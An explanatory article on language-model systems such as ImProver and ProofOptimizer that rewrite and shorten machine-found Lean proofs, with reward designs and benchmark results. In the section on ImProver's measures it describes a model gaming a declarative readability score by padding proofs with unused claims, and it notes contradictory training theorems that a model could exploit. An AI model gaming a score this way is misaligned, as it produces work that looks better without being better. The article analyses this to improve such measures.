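# Using language models to rewrite machine-found formal proofs into cleaner ones

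## Formal proofs, proof checkers and why machine-found proofs get rewritten

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a programming language, with every step explicit enough for a computer to check. AI systems usually write such proofs in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. They can now prove very hard theorems, and once Lean has checked a proof, there is little doubt that the theorem holds. But the proof may run to thousands of lines, prove the same small fact several times, and not help a mathematician understand why the theorem is true. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore used language models to rewrite such proofs, checking each rewrite with Lean before keeping it.

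*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook, distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using it to verify an existing one. Rewriting comes after both, and its aim is to replace a correct proof with a better one.

### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem with a clumsy proof:

```lean
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have h1 : p := h.left
  have h2 : q := h.right
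  have h3 : p := h1
  have h_main : q ∧ p := by
    constructor
    · exact h2
    · exact h3
  exact h_main
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, the exact claim. It takes two propositions p and q, assumes that both hold (∧ means "and", and `h` is a name for the assumption), and claims "q and p". The statement also includes every definition that the claim relies on, which matters a good deal once someone starts rewriting. The remaining lines are the proof, and they consist of tactics: commands that transform the current goal or close it. `have` proves an intermediate fact and gives it a name, `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, and `exact` closes a goal with a fact that matches it exactly. Two of the steps achieve nothing. `h3` is `h1` again under a new name, and `h_main` restates the whole theorem just so that the last line can hand it back. A clean proof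 needs one tactic, which pairs the two halves of `h` in the opposite order:

```lean
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Real provers do produce proofs like the longer version. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a proof by Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-source AI prover, that if n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, then 2n leaves remainder 1. The proof starts by restating the theorem as an intermediate fact and ends by using that fact to prove the theorem. In between, some tactics are followed by further tactics that Lean runs only if the earlier ones have left something unproved.

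Lean accepts both versions of `flip_and` because the tactics never reach its kernel, the small trusted part that checks proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a formal proof is a data structure called a proof term, which encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Tactics are small programs that build this term, and the kernel then checks that the term is a valid proof of the statement. The *Tactics* chapter of the Lean textbook gives a five-tactic proof and a two-tactic proof of "p and q and p" and shows that they produce exactly the same term, so the kernel cannot distinguish them. The longer proof of `flip_and` does leave its detours in the term, but the term is still valid.

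An unfinished Lean proof can contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing piece. Lean compiles such a file with a warning, and the proof does not count as finished until no `sorry` remains.

A fact introduced by `have` can be used only within the proof that contains it. A helper lemma is stated and proved separately, and the main proof calls it by name. *Seed-Prover* (Chen et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two proofs of 1 + 2 = 3. The first establishes 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 inside the main proof. The second proves these two facts beforehand as lemmas, so the main proof is a single line that combines them. Lean can compile each lemma separately, and later proofs can reuse it. Widely useful lemmas may be added to Mathlib, Lean's main shared mathematics library, which human reviewers maintain.

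### Why the proofs come out badly organised

Most of the strongest Lean provers were trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, Chen and colleagues set the score at 1 if the model proved the statement and 0 otherwise, so a proof of fifty lines and a proof of five thousand get the same score. The model isn't penalised for proving a fact twice or for calling a heavy automated search where a simple step would do. Adding spare tactics after the others can even help, since they may complete the proof if the earlier ones fall short and don't lower the score if they aren't needed.

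Gu and colleagues blame this reward for proofs that are correct but convoluted and redundant, and *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compile-first objective" and adds problems that concern a proof's structure more than its length. A prover may leave a reusable argument buried inside one long proof, invent a definition that the library already has, or raise Lean's resource limits so that a brute-force step can finish. All three papers infer the cause from the design of the reward. A direct test would train the same prover with and without some reward for good style and compare the proofs. The inference is still hard to fault, because a score that is the same for tidy and untidy proofs cannot teach a model to prefer tidy ones.

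A reward can also slightly favour shorter proofs, as AlphaProof's does. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 olympiad in Lean, two in algebra and one in number theory, after people had translated the problems by hand. One was the hardest problem in the contest, which only five human contestants solved.

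Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every tactic, so its training favoured short proofs. But when a goal splits into several subgoals, the system counts only the longest branch. If a proof splits into one branch of ten tactics and another of nine, AlphaProof scores it −10 from that point on, rather than −19 for all the tactics. The nine-tactic branch could repeat most of the ten-tactic branch word for word without changing the score. The designers chose this rule to encourage splits into subgoals of balanced difficulty, which helps the search. A tactic that sets off a large automated computation also gets the same −1 as a trivial one. So even this reward doesn't measure how well a proof is organised, and AlphaProof's olympiad proofs later became material for rewriting.

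Seed-Prover's training also included a formatting penalty that pushed the model to state lemmas before the main theorem. This divides proofs into lemmas but doesn't necessarily make them well structured, because the lemmas are mainly there to help the system find a proof. In its most compute-intensive mode, the system starts from about 5,000 conjectures about a problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and over several days builds up a pool of several thousand proved facts. It then ranks these facts by difficulty, relevance and proof length and selects a few hundred, which the model uses to assemble its final proof. Nothing in the procedure rewards merging two nearly identical lemmas.

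The best-known product of this method is the proof of problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a combinatorics problem. ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that the system found the right construction during the contest and needed four more days of search to complete the proof. Gu and colleagues counted 4,357 lines, with about 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. They also counted 80 theorems and 36,478 tokens, which are the symbols and words of the Lean code, excluding comments. Some of the extra length is expected in a formal proof, since a human proof can leave routine steps to the reader and a Lean proof has to account for them, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much of the length is waste.

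Axiom Math's machine-found proofs reach a similar scale to ByteDance's. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the company's proofs for a leading American university contest, and the one for problem A3 has 1,333 lines, 78 theorems and 1,701 tactics.

### The rewriting task, stated exactly

Fu and colleagues give a definition general enough to cover most of the work in this area. Let E be the environment, meaning everything available to the proof, including the imported library. Let S be the statement and p the original proof. The notation

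$$E \vdash p : S$$

means that in the environment E, Lean accepts p as a proof of S. The task is to find a new environment E′ and a new proof p′ such that

$$E' \vdash p' : S \quad\text{and}\quad (E', p') \succ_Q (E, p).$$

The condition on the left requires the new proof to establish the same S, and the one on the right requires the new version to be better than the old one by some measure of quality Q. Fu and colleagues also require that E′ = E ∪ H, where H is a set of new declarations such as helper lemmas, so a rewrite can add to E but not change what is already there. Otherwise, a rewrite could alter a definition that S uses, which would change the meaning of S without changing its wording. This is one of several ways a rewrite can pass the checker and still be wrong.

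Gu and colleagues use a narrower version. They fix a complexity measure L and look for the proof of the statement that makes L as small as possible:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{x \text{ proves } s} L(x).$$

In their main experiments, L is the token count. Their method would work with any other measure that a program can compute and that always gives the same number for the same proof. In Fu and colleagues' notation, this is the case where H is empty and "better" means "lower L".

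Lean can check whether the rewritten proof p′ proves the statement S, but choosing the quality measure Q takes judgement, and most of the disagreement in this field is about that choice. Proof length is easy to compute, but Fu and colleagues object that it favours golfing, the practice of making a proof as short as possible whether or not it becomes clearer. Counting lemmas is also flawed, because a system can score well by splitting a proof into pointless pieces. Fu and colleagues instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores each rewrite against a written rubric. This measure is less crude, but they have to establish its reliability separately.

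*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model proposes replacements and an ordinary program keeps one only if it improves the objective and Lean accepts it. In the paper's system, every required version of Lean must accept the replacement. Whatever the objective, a model that fails nine times out of ten is still useful, because a failed attempt leaves the old proof in place. The system came first among open-source entries in the Lean Refactor Arena, a competition on 60 problems at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop.

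### What a rewrite can change, and for whom

"Refactoring" is the general term for rewriting a verified proof to improve its organisation without changing its statement. It covers several operations, nearly all of which can be illustrated with a small example from Fu and colleagues. The theorem is that s ∩ t = t ∩ s for any two sets of natural numbers s and t. The proof takes an arbitrary element x and shows that if x is in s ∩ t then it is in t ∩ s, and conversely. Each direction uses the same three tactics, with identical text.

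Splitting moves each direction into its own lemma. The two lemmas then clearly make the same claim with s and t exchanged, and since the claim holds for all s and t, only one is needed and the duplicate can be removed. Fu and colleagues' extraction tool names the lemmas `mem_inter_swap_1` and `mem_inter_swap_2`, so the next step is to rename the remaining lemma, whose number no longer means anything. But Mathlib already contains the theorem, for sets of any kind of object, and replacing the whole argument with a call to the library result would make all the earlier tidying unnecessary. The order of these steps therefore matters, because a rewriter who doesn't know the library can spend a lot of effort polishing a proof that should have been replaced.

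Shortening a proof can conflict with the other operations. Gu and colleagues give the example of a machine-written proof that three numbers a, b and c, which satisfy three linear equations, have a product of −56. The original has 214 tokens. It subtracts equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds a = −4, then b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. Their system cut it to 11 tokens. In the short version, one tactic finds a = −4, another substitutes it, and a powerful arithmetic tactic handles b, c and the product without showing any working. A student would probably learn more from the long version with its detours removed.

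What makes a proof cleaner depends on who wants the rewrite. Readers want to follow the idea, so good names and well-chosen lemmas matter most to them. Gu and colleagues' token count does not penalise long names, so renaming does not change it. Library maintainers have to maintain a proof for years. They want it to use existing results instead of duplicating them, to state its lemmas generally enough for others to use, and to compile quickly, because a slow proof adds to the library's build time. They also want it to still compile after the next update of Lean or Mathlib, which *Lean Refactor* makes an explicit objective.

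People who train provers also want shorter proofs because machine-found proofs become training data for the next model, which may struggle to learn from convoluted ones. Gu and colleagues tested this by training one base model on machine-written proofs and, separately, on shortened proofs of the same problems. Training on the shortened proofs gave about 2% better performance on miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the gain is small, but the two training sets differed only in the rewriting.

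## ImProver: prompting a general model to rewrite proofs

The first language models to improve a library of formal proofs did so by proving its theorems again. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) built GPT-f, a prover for Metamath. Metamath is a much simpler proof language than Lean, and each step in it applies an axiom or an earlier theorem. They ran GPT-f on theorems already in Metamath's main library, looked for proofs shorter than the existing ones, checked that these relied on no extra axioms, and contributed 23 of them to the library. In *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) saw the same effect in Lean. More than a third of the proofs their models found were shorter than Mathlib's, and a small sample of these led to 19 changes to the library. But the models in both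 papers received only a goal to prove, not the existing proof, so they could not keep its good parts and repair the rest.

*REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started from existing proofs, but used a graph neural network instead of a language model. Zhou and colleagues took a Metamath proof that calls some theorem, replaced the call with the theorem's own proof, and trained the network to mark the inserted steps. On theorems outside its training data, the network marked exactly the right steps 19.6% of the time. Some of its other answers were valid theorems that the library lacked, including 16 that it extracted from the library's original proofs. Using all the new theorems, Zhou and colleagues could rewrite 14,092 of the library's 27,220 proofs to call them. However, the network could only extract part of an existing argument, not write a different one.

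In *ImProver*, Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) posed the general task of having a language model rewrite a working proof to improve the quality measure Q, which the user chooses. The model also receives the theorem and the file around it. The group posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They knew of no earlier method to compare with, so their baseline was the same language model with a plain request to improve the proof.

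### How the system works

ImProver involves no training. It is a program that calls the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it works only by adding to the prompt and processing the model's answers.

The most original addition concerns what the model can see. A tactic proof records commands and leaves out their effects, so a reader who wants to know what remains to be proved after the third line has to work it out or run Lean. ImProver runs Lean, extracts the state of the proof after each tactic, and writes it into the proof as a comment. For a three-tactic proof of `flip_and`, the small theorem from the previous section, the result looks like this:

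```lean
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  /-
  case left
  p q : Prop
  h : p ∧ q
  ⊢ q
  case right
  p q : Prop
  h : p ∧ q
  ⊢ p
  -/
  · exact h.right
  /- Goals Solved! -/
  · exact h.left
  /- Goals Solved! -/
```

The symbol ⊢ marks a goal, and the lines above it list what the proof may use at that point. Ahuja and colleagues call the technique Chain-of-States prompting, by analogy with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate reasoning. In ImProver, the intermediate steps come from Lean instead of from the model, so they are correct.

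ImProver also retrieves ten pairs of proofs for the theorem at hand, along with passages from Mathlib and Lean's official textbook, and adds them to the prompt. Each pair shows a proof before and after rewriting, and people prepared the pairs to show what a good rewrite looks like on the chosen measure. ImProver searches the textbook using the current error messages as well as the theorem, so a syntax error can bring up the page that explains the syntax.

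GPT-4o then makes five rounds of attempts, with three samples in each round. The system picks the best sample by preferring correct proofs to faulty ones. Between two correct proofs it picks the one with the better score, and between two faulty ones the one with fewer errors. The winner goes into the next round's prompt together with its score and any error messages. One theorem therefore takes fifteen calls to a commercial model, and the paper names cost as the system's main limitation.

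Ahuja and colleagues arrived at this design by adding one group of features at a time and keeping the best setting. On 133 textbook exercises, plain GPT-4o shortened proofs by 7.03% on average. Adding Chain-of-States and asking for the proof as a list of tactics raised this to 8.04%, and adding the ten examples raised it to 9.34%. Taking the best of five samples raised it to 15.35%, so extra attempts helped with shortening much more than extra information did.

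Chain-of-States mattered more when the aim was to add intermediate claims to a proof. In a test on 32 exercises, it nearly doubled the average gain on the declarative measure defined below, from 9.23 to 16.69 percentage points. This is probably because the model has to state an intermediate claim exactly in order to add it, and the comments contain many such statements it can copy. With error messages and syntax help, ImProver shortened 59.38% of the 32 exercises, compared with 46.88% without them, but the shortened proofs lost about half their tactics in both cases. The feedback seems to fix rewrites that would otherwise fail to compile, without making the successful ones any shorter.

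### Three measures, worked out on one theorem

Let T be the number of tactics in a proof and H the number of `have` tactics that write out the claim they prove. ImProver's three main measures are

$$\text{length} = T, \qquad \text{declarative} = \frac{H}{T}, \qquad \text{mixed} = 5H - T.$$

Length should go down and the other two should go up. The declarative measure rests on an old distinction between proofs that give a list of commands and proofs that state the facts they pass through, which a person can follow without running Lean. The mixed measure charges one point per tactic and pays five for each written-out claim, so each claim pays for itself and for four other tactics. (A fourth measure counts the errors in a proof, which makes proving a theorem from nothing a special case of rewriting.)

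Four proofs of `flip_and` score as follows. The first is the clumsy proof from the start of the previous section, with the claims `h1`, `h2`, `h3` and `h_main`. The second is the same proof without `h3` and `h_main`.

| Proof of `flip_and` | T (length) | H | Declarative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy version | 8 | 4 | 50% | +12 |
| Clumsy version without the two useless claims | 5 | 2 | 40% | +5 |
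| Three-tactic version above | 3 | 0 | 0% | −3 |
| One-tactic version | 1 | 0 | 0% | −1 |

Ranking the proofs by length gives the order most Lean users would choose. The declarative and mixed measures both rank the clumsy version first, and both scores drop when someone removes the two useless steps.

Under the heading "Degenerate Solutions", Ahuja and colleagues warn that a model can raise the declarative score by filling a proof with `have` statements that the argument never uses. Lean will accept the result because an unused true claim does not invalidate a proof. They describe their measures as deliberately simple, meant for testing the method, and leave better ones to later work. Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2024) did not include the warning in the original version, from October 2024, and called the same ratio "readability". The conference version uses a more careful name, although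 the prompt in its appendix still describes the ratio to GPT-4o as a measure of how readable a proof is.

ImProver gives the model human-written examples of declarative proofs, which are meant to keep it from padding proofs just to raise the score. One example expands a two-tactic proof into eight tactics with a single intermediate claim. That scores only 12.5%, so the example does encourage restraint. But if one of three correct samples contains padding and the others do not, the padded one will usually have the highest declarative score, and ImProver's selection rule will keep it. The paper does not report how often this happened.

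One of the paper's own success stories is a mild case. The lemma comes from a 2019 olympiad problem and concerns a function f on the integers with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The original proof has four tactics and no `have`. ImProver's version has eleven tactics and four claims, for a score of 36%. The first two claims, that f agrees with a certain linear map g everywhere and that g(a) = g(1)·a for every a, are useful. The last two repeat these facts for the particular a in the goal, but the final line could have cited the general versions directly. Without the repetitions, the proof would have nine tactics and two claims and score 22%.

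Sometimes a higher score does go with a better proof. Another lemma in the paper, from a 2023 USA olympiad problem, is that if a, b and c are positive reals with a = b + c, then c < a. The human proof uses five tactics to unpack the definitions and apply a library fact, which gives it a declarative score of 0 and a mixed score of −5. Asked to improve the mixed score, ImProver wrote a three-tactic proof that begins by stating the key inequality, c < b + c, so the first line shows why the lemma holds. This proof has a declarative score of 33% and a mixed score of +2.

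For many proofs, though, shortening conflicts with explaining. The paper's first example is a lemma from a 2022 olympiad problem, which ImProver cut from twelve tactics to six, partly by removing all three named intermediate facts in the human proof. Two of those had their claims written out, so the declarative score fell from 17% to 0. Lean users still liked the result in *ImProver discussion* (Renshaw, Buzzard and colleagues, 2024), a thread on their online forum. David Renshaw, who runs the collection that the lemma came from, asked for the shorter proof as a contribution, and Ahuja submitted it. In the same thread, Heather Macbeth proposed counting the lemmas that a proof cites by name, since a beginner has to learn each name. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) later adopted a version of this idea.

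### How much it changed

The main test used 141 theorems from three sources. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook, supplied 72 exercise solutions, which tend to be wordy. Compfiles, a collection of olympiad solutions written in Lean, supplied 26 theorems and lemmas. The other 43 came from a part of Mathlib that deals with algebraic topology. The results for length were:

| Source | Theorems | Average cut, plain GPT-4o | Average cut, ImProver | Theorems that ImProver shortened |
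|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics in Lean* | 72 | 6.25% | 30.54% | 36 (50%) |
| Compfiles | 26 | 2.75% | 18.86% | 9 (35%) |
| Mathlib | 43 | 0% | 6.19% | 5 (12%) |
| All | 141 | 3.7% | 20.96% | 50 (35.44%) |

Hardly any proof shrank by close to the overall average of 20.96%. ImProver shortened about a third of the proofs, cutting 55% of their tactics on average, and the rest got no shorter. The averages also weight every theorem equally, however long its proof. A Mathlib proof that went from three tactics to one counts as a 67% cut, while the olympiad lemma that went from twelve to six counts as 50%.

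On the declarative measure, ImProver raised the ratio by an average of 9.34 percentage points, compared with 2.21 for plain GPT-4o, and improved 24.56% of the theorems. On the mixed measure, the averages were 27.31 for ImProver and 3.51 for GPT-4o, but the paper does not define the unit.

The comparison with plain GPT-4o is uneven because ImProver got fifteen attempts per theorem and the baseline got only one. Extra samples produced much of the gain in the design tests, so a baseline with fifteen attempts would surely have closed some of the gap, but the paper doesn't include one. The textbook results may also slightly overstate ImProver's performance, because Ahuja and colleagues chose its settings on exercises from chapters 3 to 5 of *Mathematics in Lean*, and the main test draws on chapters 4 and 5 as well as later ones.

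The share of theorems improved is a much better guide to what ImProver can do than its accuracy, which is 100% on every measure and every source, against 26.36% for plain GPT-4o on length. Accuracy here means the share of theorems for which the system returned a correct proof. When all fifteen attempts fail, ImProver returns the original proof, which counts as correct. In one of the design tests, the final configuration produced a correct proof for 60.61% of the exercises without this fallback and 100% with it, while the average cut and the share of theorems improved did not change. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can reach 100% by returning the input, and for that reason they did not use accuracy to choose their settings. The fallback does benefit users, since running ImProver cannot leave a library with a broken proof.

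There are two plausible reasons why the Mathlib proofs improved least. Ahuja and colleagues point to difficulty, since these are research-level theorems and GPT-4o often fails to write any new proof of them that compiles. The other is that Mathlib's reviewers already insist on concise proofs, which leaves little to cut. But a terse proof has plenty of room for added intermediate claims, and ImProver still raised the declarative ratio of the Mathlib proofs by only 4.63 points, compared with 13.45 for the textbook. Plain GPT-4o, given the same task, produced a proof that compiled for just two of the 43 theorems. Difficulty therefore seems to account for a good part of the shortfall. Consistent with this, when ImProver did shorten a proof, the average cut was between 53% and 57% for all three sources, so the harder theorems mostly reduced its chance of finding a correct rewrite and had little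 effect on how good the rewrite was.

If correctness is the bottleneck, a stronger model should help a lot, as Ahuja and colleagues predicted. GPT-4o was a weak prover even by the standards of 2024. Given the miniF2F theorems without proofs, ImProver proved 16.39% of them in eight attempts each, and plain GPT-4o proved 9.02%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so ImProver's percentages are a poor guide to what the same prompts would achieve today.

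A more lasting limitation is that people wrote all the test proofs. Most were short and already organised with some care. Machine-found proofs are often far longer, and Chain-of-States lengthens the prompt further by repeating the available assumptions and remaining goals after every tactic. Gu and colleagues report that prompting systems of this kind shorten human-written proofs but are ineffective on the long proofs that Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 produce, so they trained a model instead.

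## ProofOptimizer: training a model to shorten proofs

ProofOptimizer, which appeared in October 2025, was the first language model trained to simplify Lean proofs. It is small, with 7 billion parameters, and takes long proofs written by AI provers as input. Training such a model would normally require many pairs of long and short proofs of the same theorems. No such collection existed when Gu and colleagues, then at Meta's AI research laboratory, built ProofOptimizer, so they used Lean to produce one. When a model proposes several rewrites of a proof, Lean rejects the broken ones, and the model can train on the shortest valid one.

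### Where the training proofs came from

Gu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, and trained it on about a billion tokens of Lean-related text. Existing problem sets were a poor source of proofs for it to shorten because they were mostly calculations phrased as theorems. So the group trained another model to turn a written solution into a Lean outline of two to ten steps, with `sorry` in place of each step's proof. They made each `sorry` a separate theorem, which gave them 518,000. They discarded the 41% that a fixed list of automated tactics could prove, since these were too easy. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of the rest, with four attempts at each. Those proofs, with a median length of 204 tokens, became the training set.

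The paper's sample outline shows that this process can let in defective theorems. It assumes that a sequence b doubles at every step, that b(1) = 1, and that the first three terms add up to 7. But in Lean the sequence starts at b(0), which must be 1/2, so the first three terms add up to 3.5. The assumptions contradict each other, so any statement can be proved from them. A model could therefore shorten a proof of such a theorem by deriving the contradiction instead of proving the intended result. Gu and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 145,000 theorems have this defect.

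### Two ways to train the model

The main version of ProofOptimizer uses three rounds of expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly trains on its own best verified outputs. In each round, the model writes four rewrites of every proof, and Lean checks which are correct. If the shortest correct rewrite is at most 80% as long as the proof it came from, the pair becomes a training example. This threshold is meant to teach substantial simplifications rather than trivial ones. Each later round starts from the shortened proofs and adds pairs that match an original proof with its latest version, which show the model bigger cuts than it has yet made in one step.

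The other version replaces the third round with reinforcement learning. For an original proof x and a rewrite y, with lengths |x| and |y| in tokens, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|}$$

if y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 60 earns 0.4. The first version of the paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|, although the text describes the reward as relative shortening. With that sign the same cut would earn −0.4, less than a rewrite that fails to compile, and the model would learn to fail or to return its input. The trained model plainly did neither, so the error must be in the printed formula and not in the code. The conference version, which Gu and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, has the correct sign.

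The two methods produce models with different strengths. The percentages below are the average reduction in length per proof, measured after a simple clean-up described in the next part. A failed attempt counts as no reduction.

| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
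| Base model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning does much better than expert iteration with one attempt and somewhat worse with 32, because its reward favours rewrites that do well on average. Suppose one style of rewriting always cuts 30%, and a riskier style cuts 80% one time in ten and otherwise fails. The safe style earns 0.3 on average and the risky one 0.08, so training pushes the model towards the safe style. But someone who can run 64 attempts should prefer the risky style, which will almost certainly succeed at least once. The main results allow many attempts, so the group chose the expert-iteration model for them.

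Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model from Google in 2025, did about as well as the untuned base model when both had 32 attempts. Adding the proof state after each tactic to Gemini's prompt, as ImProver does, improved its best-of-32 results by only about a point. GPT-4o's best of 32 attempts reduced the average length of PutnamBench proofs from 1,359 tokens to 1,336. These results support the claim that prompting works badly on long machine-found proofs, but the group tested only one plain prompt, with and without proof states. They did not test the full ImProver system, which also uses retrieved examples and rounds of feedback.

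### Shortening the same proof repeatedly

Before the model sees a proof, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) removes tactics that have no effect. An example from Axiom Math's *simplify_theorems*, a similar tool, is a proof of 1 = 1 that reads `rfl <;> rfl`. The first `rfl` proves the theorem, so the second does nothing and can be removed. This method is safe, but it would leave the clumsy proof of `flip_and` untouched, because each useless `have` adds a fact and so changes the proof's state.

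The model then generates 64 rewrites of the cleaned proof, and the shortest one that Lean accepts becomes the input for the next round. There are six such rounds in total, followed by two with 1,024 attempts each, which brings the total to 2,432 attempts per proof, compared with ImProver's fifteen. The test set consisted of the shortest proof that Goedel-Prover-V2 had found for each of 194 miniF2F problems and 75 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems.

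| | Original | After linter | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, average tokens | 334 | 302 | 144 | 104 | 75 |
| miniF2F, average cut | | 9.2% | 76.6% | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, average tokens | 1,468 | 1,359 | 1,123 | 969 | 811 |
| PutnamBench, average cut | | 7.4% | 34.8% | 47.1% | 57.2% |

As with ImProver, the average cuts count every proof equally, whatever its length. The total number of tokens in the PutnamBench proofs fell by 45%, less than the average cut, because the longest proofs shrank least. Long proofs have more to remove, but the model's rewrites of them are more likely to be incorrect. In one batch of 64 attempts per proof, 63% of the rewrites were correct for miniF2F, but only 27% for PutnamBench. Many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single call to an automated tactic, so part of the 87.9% cut comes from easy problems where the prover had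 missed a one-line solution.

ImProver had benefited from passing Lean's error messages back to its model. Gu and colleagues tried something similar, giving Goedel-Prover-V2 each failed rewrite and its error messages to repair. On PutnamBench, it repaired 613 of 3,512 failures. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals, and only 5 were shorter than the best rewrite ProofOptimizer had already found, or 11 after linting. On miniF2F, it repaired 62% of the failures, but fewer than 5% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the existing best, even after linting.

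Repair lowered the average PutnamBench length slightly, to 1,107 tokens. A second round of 64 ordinary attempts lowered it to 1,095 with much less computation, since the repair model, Goedel-Prover-V2, is over four times as large as ProofOptimizer and reasons at length before answering. One repaired proof in the paper suggests why repair did less well. The failed rewrite had dropped a check of several cases, and Goedel-Prover-V2 restored that check along with much of the original proof's layout. It was trained to write correct proofs but not to keep them short, so it tends to put back what ProofOptimizer took out. A repair model also trained to keep proofs short might do better, but the experiment doesn't test that.

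### Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs

The hardest test used Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the 4,357-line proof of problem 1.

| Problem | Theorems in the file | Tokens before | Tokens after | Cut | Checking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 52 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 88 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25× |
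| 5 | 14 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81× |

The paper's main text lists the last two speed-ups under problems 3 and 4, but its detailed results list them under 4 and 5. Each problem took 15 to 20 rounds of 64 to 4,096 attempts, and about 3,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Gu and colleagues call this a demonstration rather than a controlled study, and they gave more attempts to the theorems that seemed most compressible.

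These files are too long for the model to handle whole, so it shortened each theorem's proof separately, seeing only the statements of the other theorems that proof used. Every theorem kept its statement, so the shortened proof of problem 1 still has 80 theorems, including any near-duplicates. The model could not merge near-duplicates, replace them with a more general lemma, or delete a lemma that no other proof needed any more. The token count covers only proofs, so it would not have encouraged the model to remove redundant statements either. Gu and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and Fu and colleagues later worked on designing better lemmas.

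Users on the Lean forum were pleased that Gu and colleagues had built a "golfing model", but Kim Morrison was uneasy that one prover had written all the training proofs. The olympiad results are somewhat reassuring, because proofs from a different system, Seed-Prover, still shrank by about half, though with roughly ten times the usual number of attempts. Other users pointed out that the group had not tried the model on Mathlib's human-written proofs. Outsiders cannot easily run that test because, as *Lean Refactor* notes, the trained model is not public. For the same reason, *Lean Refactor* could compare its own system with ProofOptimizer only on the two benchmarks for which Gu and colleagues had released shortened proofs.

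### What shortening does to the argument

Some shortened proofs are plainly better. Problem A1 of the 1990 Putnam competition concerns a sequence that starts 2, 3, 6 and continues by a rule that computes each term from the previous three. The task is to show that T(n) = n! + 2ⁿ. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof has 320 tokens, and in outline its main part looks like this:

```lean
have h_main : ∀ n, T n = n! + 2 ^ n := by
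  intro n
  have h1 : T n = n! + 2 ^ n := by
    have h2 : ∀ n, T n = n! + 2 ^ n := by
      -- the actual argument, by induction
    exact h2 n
  exact h1
```

The original proof has three statements of the formula, first for every n, then for one n, then for every n again, before any step that proves it. The induction repeats the same block of three tactics for each of the three starting values, and the general step ends in a string of overlapping simplification commands. ProofOptimizer's version has 34 tokens. It does the induction once, uses one tactic for each starting value, and finishes the general step with two. It keeps the same argument, which the reader can now see at a glance.

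The paper's main example is less clear-cut. Problem A1 of the 1968 Putnam is to prove that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral from 0 to 1, and ProofOptimizer cut the proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The long version divides one polynomial by another, splits the integral in two, evaluates the polynomial part as 22/7, and obtains π from the arctangent function. The short version keeps the division and leaves the rest to general-purpose simplification tactics. It is far more pleasant to look at, but it no longer shows the arctangent, so the reader can't see why π appears.

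ProofOptimizer removed nearly all of the argument from a proof of a problem in the 1984 AIME, an American school competition. The theorem is that if a sequence u goes up by 1 at each step and its terms from u(1) to u(98) add up to 137, the even-numbered ones add up to 93. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof takes about 80 lines. It shows that u(n) = u(0) + n, uses the total to get 98·u(0) + 4851 = 137, and computes the required sum as 49·u(0) + 2450, which is 93. ProofOptimizer's version is `simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]` followed by `linarith`. The first tactic writes out both sums term by term, and the second solves the resulting equations. The new proof is five tokens long because a tactic's name counts as one token however much work the tactic does. Lean takes 10.84 seconds to check it, compared with 0.91 seconds for the long proof.

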